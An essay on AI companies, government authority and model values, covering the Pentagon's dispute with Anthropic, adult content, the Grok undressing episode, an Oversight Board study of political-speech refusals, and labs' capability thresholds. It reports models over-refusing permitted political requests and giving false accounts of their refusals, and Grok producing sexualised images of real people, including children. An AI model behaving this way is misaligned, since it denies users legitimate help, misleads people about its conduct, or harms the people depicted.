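Limits that refer to existing law don't cover what lawmakers have not addressed. The clearest example is data that anyone can buy. US agencies may legally buy Americans' data from brokers, including their phones' location records. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that an agency that uses AI to analyse enough of this data may in effect be conducting mass surveillance, and that no law prohibits it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

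Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency buys a year of location records for a million phones. An analyst needs a working day to turn one phone's records into an account of where its owner sleeps and whom she visits. At 250 working days a year, the whole set would take 4,000 years of an analyst's time, so nobody attempts it. A model that needs one minute per phone, running as 1,000 copies at once, would finish in about 17 hours. The law is the same in both cases, but the model removes the need for all that labour, which had been people's main protection.

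A clause that only requires use to be lawful permits this. OpenAI's February wording might have permitted it too, because a government lawyer could argue that data anyone can buy is not "private", or that monitoring under a written procedure is not "unconstrained". Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, conceded that weekend that the company couldn't protect against an agency buying commercial datasets, though she said the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

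The March additions are much better on this point. They explicitly mention commercially acquired data, and they bar intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called them a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that they did nothing about weapons. They also bring OpenAI close to a prohibition that Anthropic had sought and failed to get, according to a report in The Atlantic.

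The new terms still have gaps. They prohibit "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who incidentally collects thousands of Americans' records while searching for a foreign suspect may not have broken them. Anthropic's wording also has a gap, because "mass surveillance" has no agreed meaning, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it begins at a thousand phones or a million. Anthropic also could not see what the department did with Claude, so it would have depended on the department to interpret the term honestly and report any breach.

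### If the rules change

Laws change, and a department can change its own policies without asking Congress. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so that a later loosening would not apply to its models.

The contract's published wording only partly supports that claim. The sentence on testing cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence on human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", without giving a date. Bullock thought the contract seemed to hold the department to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but that the department could rewrite its weapons policies whenever it wanted. Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract.

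Members of Congress have to vote in public to legalise a new kind of surveillance, and voters can punish them for it. The department can loosen a policy directive simply by revising it. A supplier that ties its limits to department policy therefore lets the customer change the limits on itself, which is hard to describe as deference to the public.

OpenAI, however, has the stronger position on enforcement, because it runs its own safety software, can update the filters that check prompts, and has cleared engineers working alongside the military. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thought people at Anthropic had expected too much of contract language. That is a fair point, since a prohibition that nobody can check relies heavily on trust. Oddly, though, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but kept the technical means to refuse some of those uses, while Anthropic,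 which the government accused of seeking a veto, had no such means once it had delivered its model.

### Altman on elected government

Altman defended the agreement partly as a matter of principle. He said he was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives over officials who answer to Congress and ultimately to voters. He wrote that he was terrified by the prospect of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government.

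He added that he would also be terrified if the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. In the same session, he said OpenAI would refuse to take part even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution" (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)). OpenAI had also announced three red lines. Two were essentially the same as Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

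If Congress legalised mass surveillance and the courts upheld the law, Altman would still say no, which is awkward for the principle that elected government should decide. He could reply that he defers to the Constitution, not to whoever holds office, but somebody has to judge what the Constitution prohibits, and in this case Altman would be overruling the courts.

Altman would do better to say that OpenAI would only be refusing to take part, not deciding for everyone. But that defence works just as well for Anthropic's refusal in February. Altman seems to have partly accepted this, since he called the designation a very bad decision and asked the department to reverse it. The companies' real disagreement was over whether existing law, plus some technical safeguards, already protected the limits they both wanted.

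### The argument against a private veto

The Pentagon's objection is more reasonable than Hegseth's language about "arrogance and betrayal" makes it sound. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, Congress funds those forces and writes the laws that bind them, and judges can stop unlawful orders. A company that makes fighter jets does not get to approve their targets, and few people would want it to be able to ground the aircraft because it disliked a war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Nobody elected Amodei, and a democracy has good reason to refuse a supplier that power even when the supplier means well.

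A supplier's restrictions can also cause trouble during a battle. Suppose a hundred drones attack a ship faster than its crew can react, and the captain wants a model to control the defensive guns. Somebody has to decide within seconds whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is what they meant, it was a bad offer, because a crew under that kind of attack would have no time to call.

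The department can read a contract's terms, but it has a much harder time inspecting the values that a developer trains into a model, and it needs new versions to keep up with its adversaries. An official who knows that the developer objects to certain lawful missions may reasonably wonder how the next version will behave on similar ones. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington took this worry seriously, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

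The department also said it did not want either use that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). On this view, Anthropic was asking to police, as a private company, laws that courts and inspectors already enforce.

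Finally, the Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic's refusal more force than an ordinary supplier's, at least until the department could replace Claude. Michael acknowledged in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Anthropic's reply

Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he presented the exceptions as advice about a product the company understood better than its customer did. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer can warn that a product is unsafe for some uses, such as a parachute below a certain height, without trying to make military decisions.

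The argument is less persuasive for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended, but its main concern was that Claude would do the job too well, making possible surveillance that lawmakers never considered. Anthropic acknowledged that this objection rested on its values. A company may refuse work on those grounds, but it can't claim special expertise about how much surveillance Americans should accept.

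Anthropic had the better evidence on the risk of sabotage. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. Much of the suspicion came from an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

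Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier, which it has now done. Michael said in September that the move to models from OpenAI and xAI was about 90% complete, and in October Palantir's technology chief said that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). A developer's veto is weak if the customer can switch suppliers in about seven months, although that is a long time during a war.

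The Pentagon's argument supports its right to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic never denied, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

### Two rulings

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under the older statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" or subvert a system. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them in public. Her evidence included the timing of an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation. It contained a draft contract and the message "I think we are very close here", which suggests that Michael did not suspect Anthropic of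 sabotage.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

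Henderson's reading seems more natural. Every developer shapes its model through training, so on the majority's reading almost any supplier that openly declines a use could qualify as a security risk. The majority's ruling stands for now, however. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. As of early December, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider boycott.

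### Deferring to a customer

The government in this dispute was a customer that wanted to use the product on other people, so it is a poor substitute for the public authority companies have in mind when they say society should decide. Congress comes closer, but it has not settled the question of bought data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. A company that signs a lawful-use clause therefore lets the customer decide any question that Congress has left open.

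The ban also makes it harder to tell why other companies defer to the government. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its two-year contract. Any supplier that now accepts "all lawful uses" may sincerely believe that elected officials should decide, or it may fear similar losses. Altman said the government had not threatened OpenAI, and there is no evidence that it did. But Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label, so a company in that position would be under pressure even without an explicit threat.

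Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the other laboratories should have "closed ranks" with Anthropic. A joint refusal would have protected the two limits better than any one company could. It would also have strengthened the Pentagon's complaint about a private veto, because an elected government would have had no other capable supplier. Legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons would provide the same protection without a private veto.

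None of this makes Anthropic's two limits correct, or gives AI companies a general right to decide how much risk the public should bear. A government can punish a company unfairly over a question that government should still decide. The case for public limits on releasing dangerous models is as strong as it was before February.

Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would have tested deference to government more severely. If he had carried it out and the courts had upheld the order, Anthropic would have faced a legal command and could no longer have said it was merely declining a sale. A company that believes elected governments should have the final say would then have had to hand over Claude without the restrictions or explain why its belief did not apply. OpenAI would face the same choice under a similar order, because Altman has promised to refuse mass surveillance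 even if it became legal.

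## Sexual content, political speech and the values of a model

Four months before OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement, Altman already argued that some decisions about sexual content were not his company's to make. In October 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. Critics including the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

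### Erotica and film ratings

Altman argued that adults should be free to use AI as they like, and that a company nobody elected has no standing to stop them. The first claim is better and doesn't depend on the second. An erotic story mostly affects the adult who asked for it, so consent through the market works fairly well here, though it fails for pandemics. Altman was also deferring to customers rather than asking a government for a rule.

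OpenAI still had to set limits on this freedom. According to Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, its February 2025 model specification prohibited only sexual content involving minors, and Fortune (2025) reported that it permitted written erotica in "appropriate contexts". For the new "adult mode", OpenAI planned to allow explicit text but no explicit images, audio or video (Engadget, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). The company would also choose how to check ages and how many mistakes to accept. These choices may all be sensible, but they reflect OpenAI's own judgments about sexual morality and risk.

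Altman modeled the policy on the R rating for films. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quotes him as wanting to do something similar to the way "society differentiates other appropriate boundaries". In the United States, however, no government agency rates films. The studios' trade association created the system in 1968, partly to keep states and cities from censoring films, and it employs a board of parents to assign the ratings. Cinemas have agreed to turn unaccompanied children away from R-rated films, though no federal law requires it. The comparison therefore supports a point Altman didn't make, that an unelected private body can set limits on sexual content and have the public largely accept them.

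Film raters do not make the films they rate, and a producer who dislikes a rating can appeal. OpenAI's plan lacked these safeguards. The company would have rated its own product, using categories it could rewrite. A closer equivalent to film ratings would be a joint body for all the large chatbots, with outside raters.

Even that would miss one harm, because a chatbot, unlike a film, can talk to a lonely person every night for a year. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, wrote after Altman's announcement that AI romance worried her more than AI erotica because it could leave users vulnerable to the company behind the AI.

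OpenAI postponed the adult mode from December 2025 to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the objections. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Advisers feared unhealthy attachments, and some investors thought the reputational risk too high for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI's system for guessing ages was also wrong about 10% of the time, so it could mistake some minors for adults. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

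So employees, advisers and investors, who weren't elected either, kept the old limit in place, and they were probably right. Meanwhile OpenAI wrote stricter limits for young users, which suggests that a company can police quite a lot without an electoral mandate. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced that the company had added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its model specification. In August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

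### Grok and pictures of real people

The case for leaving the choice to the customer fails when the customer wants a sexual picture of somebody else. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* notes that the victims included children.

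Musk, like Altman, cited R-rated films as a comparison. He wrote in January that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as those films do, and that the rules in other countries would vary with their laws.

xAI changed its limits twice within a week. On 9 January it restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to trace but didn't prohibit what they were doing. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people on the platform to put them in revealing clothes, and this applied to every user. For generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, X took a different approach and blocked them only in places where they were illegal.

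The company chose to ban editing itself, but its geographical block let local law decide what to prohibit. The block is flawed because it depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person in the picture. If a woman lives in a country that bans such images, the block does not stop a user in a country that permits them.

Regulators acted without waiting for the companies to ask. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own later that month.

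Legislators had already defined much of this harm. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. A missing definition therefore explains very little of what went wrong, at least with nude images. Laws differ on whether a picture of someone in a bikini counts as intimate, and a company could reasonably ask a legislature to settle that. While it waited, xAI could still have blocked both kinds of image everywhere, although this would have blocked some harmless holiday pictures too.

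### Criticism of governments

Following local law is more troubling when the law protects rulers from criticism. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested whether such laws affect what ten AI models from six companies will write (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026).

In March 2026 the researchers made seven kinds of request, such as a protest flyer, a satirical limerick or a yes-or-no opinion. Each request named one of four targets, such as the head of state or the ruling party, in one of ten places. Five of the places actively punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers repeated each request five times, for a total of 14,000 requests across all the models, and 13,524 of these produced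 a usable response. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address and queried the models directly, not through apps such as ChatGPT.

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) singles out China, at 45%. The gap did not extend to the other requests. The models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused almost every request to justify violence or joke about it (94% and 92%).

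The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4 Fast** | 0% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 23% | 24% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 30% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 1% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 7% | 35% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 16% | 59% |

Two models refused nothing, so a developer can build a model without this bias. But this openness had a drawback, as Gemini 3 Flash also wrote justifications of violence against the authorities 46% of the time, more than any other model.

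Some refusals cited local law. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the King of Thailand, it replied that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to the monarchy. Other refusals cited policies that the Board could not find. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it could not criticise him "or any other political leader". But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

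As the Board points out, these explanations are poor evidence of the cause because a model can confidently give a false account of its own behaviour. Gemini's reply doesn't prove that Google told it to obey Thai law. The model may instead have learned from its training text that criticism of the Thai king usually comes with a warning.

The wording of the requests weakens one of the Board's inferences. The Board worries that people planning a protest in Brisbane about events in China would get less help, although their protest is legal. But every flyer request opened with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. Refusing may still be the wrong way to protect such a user, but it is different from siding with the king. The limerick requests didn't imply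 that the user was in the country, and most models refused them less often. Concern for the user's safety also appears in the models' opinions. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned "risk" in their reasoning in 57% of cases for restrictive places and 12% for permissive ones.

Local law alone doesn't explain the results for Taiwan either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, against 7.5% for the other permissive places, although Taiwan does not punish people for mocking its leaders. The model may have learned to avoid topics Beijing finds sensitive, or to avoid controversy in general. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones, with a confidence interval from about 2.8 to 27. The gap is very probably real,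 but its size is uncertain. The sample covered only ten places, and most of the companies have since released newer models.

No company in the study had announced that it would apply Thai law to a user in Australia. A developer can apparently end up deferring to a foreign government without deciding to. The Board asks for disclosure, which seems a modest request of a company that says it respects public authority. Companies would disclose government requests that affect their models, and tell users when a law has influenced a refusal and which law it was.

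### Asking the public

A company that wants outside authority for its model's values can also ask the public directly. OpenAI tried this in May 2023 with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for people to deliberate about how AI should behave. Nearly a thousand teams applied. OpenAI said the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being, and the grants funded prototypes of a process rather than rules for ChatGPT.

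Anthropic went further that autumn by training a model on the results of a public consultation. With the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, it recruited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, and asked them what rules an AI should follow. Participants used the website Polis to submit statements and vote on one another's, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

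The researchers kept statements that had support across the opinion groups that Polis found in the votes. One way to score this is to multiply the groups' levels of agreement. For example, a hypothetical statement that 95% of one group and 40% of the other accept scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 70% of each group accept scores 0.49, so it ranks higher, even though the first may have more supporters in total if the group that favors it is much larger. The method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes statements that divide the groups. Statements that put the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, divided the participants and were left out of the public's constitution.

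About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each text. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. The two models reflected similar political views, so the public's participation seems to have changed little about politics, perhaps because the method had already removed the political disagreements.

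In March 2024, Anthropic added at least one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for the Claude 3 models, but it did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's.

OpenAI consulted the public on its model specification in 2025. More than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with what its specification implied, found broad agreement and made some changes where they differed. Participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow erotica for consenting adults, but in August the company held that change back for more research and product work. Two months later, Altman said OpenAI was not the moral police. He had some public support for the policy, and citing it would have made his case better than citing film ratings did.

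Both companies reserve final authority for themselves in their model specifications. OpenAI's gives the most authority to rules that only OpenAI can set, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models and then from users. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when those who instruct Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic attributes this authority to current laws and norms, which make it responsible for Claude, and not to any special wisdom of its own. It also allows Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, with something seriously unethical.

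### A government definition of neutrality

The US government has already tried to define the values of a model. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy a large language model (the kind behind chatbots) only if it meets two principles. The model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be "neutral" and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

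The order responded to a real grievance. A user who asks for a picture of George Washington should get one that looks like him, but one of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, much as Google's Gemini did in early 2024.

The order is weak as a definition, though. It names a harm, ideological bias, and lets an agency end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model, but it gives no threshold for how much slant is too much. Brookings reasonably asked what the ban on dogmas means in practice. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts whose incorporation into a model counts as DEI. Suppose an official asks the model whether employers discriminate by race. In a well-known American experiment from 2004, invented applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more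 calls from employers than otherwise identical applicants with black-sounding names. The principle of truthfulness requires the model to report that finding. But an official who dislikes the answer could complain that it is dogma, so a nervous supplier might train the model to play the finding down, and the government's demand for neutrality would have made the model less neutral.

The guidance that followed was milder. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restated the principle without the words "such as DEI". In it, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and to update their policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must ask suppliers for their usage policy, model documentation, user instructions and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask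 for the results of bias tests and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. The last item is close to what the Oversight Board wants, though the Board starts from a very different position. The order itself lets suppliers satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgements, for instance in a published model specification.

Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance because it lets suppliers evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation is a weakness if the aim is to catch bias, but it also limits how far officials can impose their own views. Pressure on suppliers has since grown. In March 2026, a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, required them to make commercial efforts to ensure that their AI complied with the principles. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft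 dropped the reference to efforts and requires suppliers to ensure compliance. No supplier can guarantee this, because a model may always give an answer that some official considers partisan.

### Free speech and the limits of deference

A government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. It can ask for an office assistant that doesn't express political opinions, just as it can ask this of a press officer. Trump's order recognizes this difference and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But a company that trains one model for all its customers may find it cheapest to give them all the version that federal buyers want. American courts let the government attach conditions to what its money pays for, but don't let it use that money to control what recipients say elsewhere. A company would be safer building a separate federal version, if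 it can afford to.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission went beyond procurement and proposed to treat undisclosed ideological steering of an AI system as a possible deception of consumers (FTC, 2026). The narrow version of this idea is fine, because a company that advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly trains it to favour one party has lied about its product, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. In the commission's own example, as Arnold & Porter (2026) describe it, a company might secretly distort factual answers to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". That case is harder to accept, because enforcing the rule would require officials to determine what the undistorted history is.

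EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the commission would decide which AI answers are accurate enough. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, noted that the proposal identified no deceived consumers and cited two Supreme Court decisions against it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court gave video games full First Amendment protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social network's selection of posts as expression and rejected the idea that a state may change that selection to get a better balance of views.

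Courts have not settled whether these precedents cover a model's answers. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) sets out the case that the answers are probably protected, partly because users have a right to receive information even if the machine has no right to speak. However, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The users' right seems the sounder basis for protection, because if Congress banned chatbots from calling a president corrupt, the ban would mainly harm people who wanted to ask about the subject.

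Suppose a company adopts the same ban voluntarily because it thinks elected officials should decide what is harmful. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so users would have little chance of overturning the ban in court unless they could show that officials had coerced the company. The company's deference would give the government a power that the Constitution denies it. The case for deference is therefore weaker here than for dangerous capabilities, since a government has a much larger stake in what a billion people read about its own conduct than in how easily strangers can make a pathogen.

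The argument doesn't apply to narrow offences such as fraud, threats and sexual images of children. Legislatures can and do define these, and courts check the definitions. The images that Grok's users made of real people belong in the same category. An AI company should follow such laws and often be stricter than they require, but it shouldn't ask a government which political opinions a model may express.

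The obvious reply is Altman's point about unelected executives, that somebody will shape those opinions anyway and voters can at least remove a government. This is a strong argument. A slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal to write a limerick, so customers can't easily punish the company by leaving. Competition won't help much if most people get their information from three or four models that lean the same way. The companies' record on neutrality is also mixed, according to the Oversight Board's figures.

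Contrary to the reply's assumption, a government could reduce the companies' power without taking it over. It could require developers to publish their model specifications and any government requests that change a model's answers, and it could fund outside tests like the Board's. Officials would not have to decide whether an opinion is correct.

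## Dangerous capabilities: the thresholds labs set and the ones they ask for

Companies have a better case for requesting public rules on dangerous capabilities than on speech. A government gains power over its critics by deciding which opinions a model may express, but much less of that power by deciding how much a model may help someone who wants to make a pathogen. Companies have also written their own detailed rules on dangerous capabilities, which are a good guide to how precise their requests could be.

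### Three thresholds for one weapon

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each express the biological weapons threshold in their safety frameworks in words. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background. The "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers meaningful help that enables novices to create a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) covers help to people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale.

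| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the model must add** | Significant help to make and use weapons | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| **Who judges** | Chief executive and one other officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| **What follows** | Safeguards and a published risk report | Safeguards before release | An approved safety case before release |
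| **If rivals do less** | Its industry-wide recommendations do not bind it alone | It may adjust its requirements, on four conditions | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on theirs |

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is well drafted because a fixed baseline prevents the gradual increase in risk shown in the earlier example of ten 10% steps.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is also the strictest of the three. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may relax a requirement, but only after confirming that the risk has changed, announcing the adjustment, and judging that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it would stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind sets none of these conditions.

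But whether a model has reached a threshold depends on what "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" mean, and company officials decide that. They have sometimes been cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and that July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. Both decisions were probably right. But if either company had decided the opposite on the same evidence, no outsider could have shown that it had broken its own rule.

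### The promise made in Seoul

Two years before companies were asking Congress to act, governments had asked the companies to set the thresholds themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they had chosen them. Governments would contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". If the companies couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it.

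Four more companies joined later. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, including the three in the table. So most signatories published a framework, but few did quite what they had promised. A typical framework identifies a capability that triggers extra safeguards. An intolerable risk is the level of risk, remaining after those safeguards, at which the company must stop. The frameworks mostly describe that level with adjectives.

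xAI is a partial exception. In its August 2025 framework, it said its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone can check a figure like that and see its flaws. If each rewording of a dangerous question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 versions would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and the company might suspend the account first. But the figure limits how often the model answers, and gives little indication of how many people might die. A critic can make that argument because xAI published a number rather than a phrase like "significantly help".

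### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

Anthropic used to have the clearest stopping rule. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause if its ability to train more powerful models outran its ability to make them safe. By October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

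In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral promise to pause and replaced it with the narrower commitments described earlier, which don't cover a close race against a careless rival. It gave several reasons:

- Government had moved slowly, and Washington had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
- Tests often left a model in a grey area, where Anthropic could show neither that it was dangerous nor that it was safe, and this made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
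- The strongest security measures it had planned might be beyond any one company without help from government.
- If it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone.

The last reason is the best, and the earlier discussion of competition covers the arguments for it. The third is odd because it describes the case the promise was meant to cover. A company that promises to pause if it can't protect a model has foreseen that it might be unable to protect it. The grey area is a poor reason too, since in May 2025 Anthropic treated the same kind of uncertainty as grounds for more caution.

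The change still has some merit. Anthropic had probably become unwilling to stop alone, and a promise that a company won't keep misleads people who rely on it. The new policy also commits Anthropic to regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases, which give critics more to examine than the old policy did. But after February, nothing in Anthropic's policy would reliably stop it from releasing a dangerous model in a close race, so preventing that depends heavily on the law it asks for.

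### Anthropic's request to Congress

Anthropic (2026) set out that law in its Advanced AI Framework, published on 10 June and written mainly for the US federal government. The obligations would apply to a developer if its models take more than 10²⁵ operations (individual computer calculations) to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

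Suppose a start-up trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $200 million and spends $400 million on research. It meets the first criterion but neither part of the second, so the rules would not apply to it even if its model were very good at designing pathogens. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests adding a capability test later. It also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

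The framework covers specific harms: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. Anthropic chose them because it considers them severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change.

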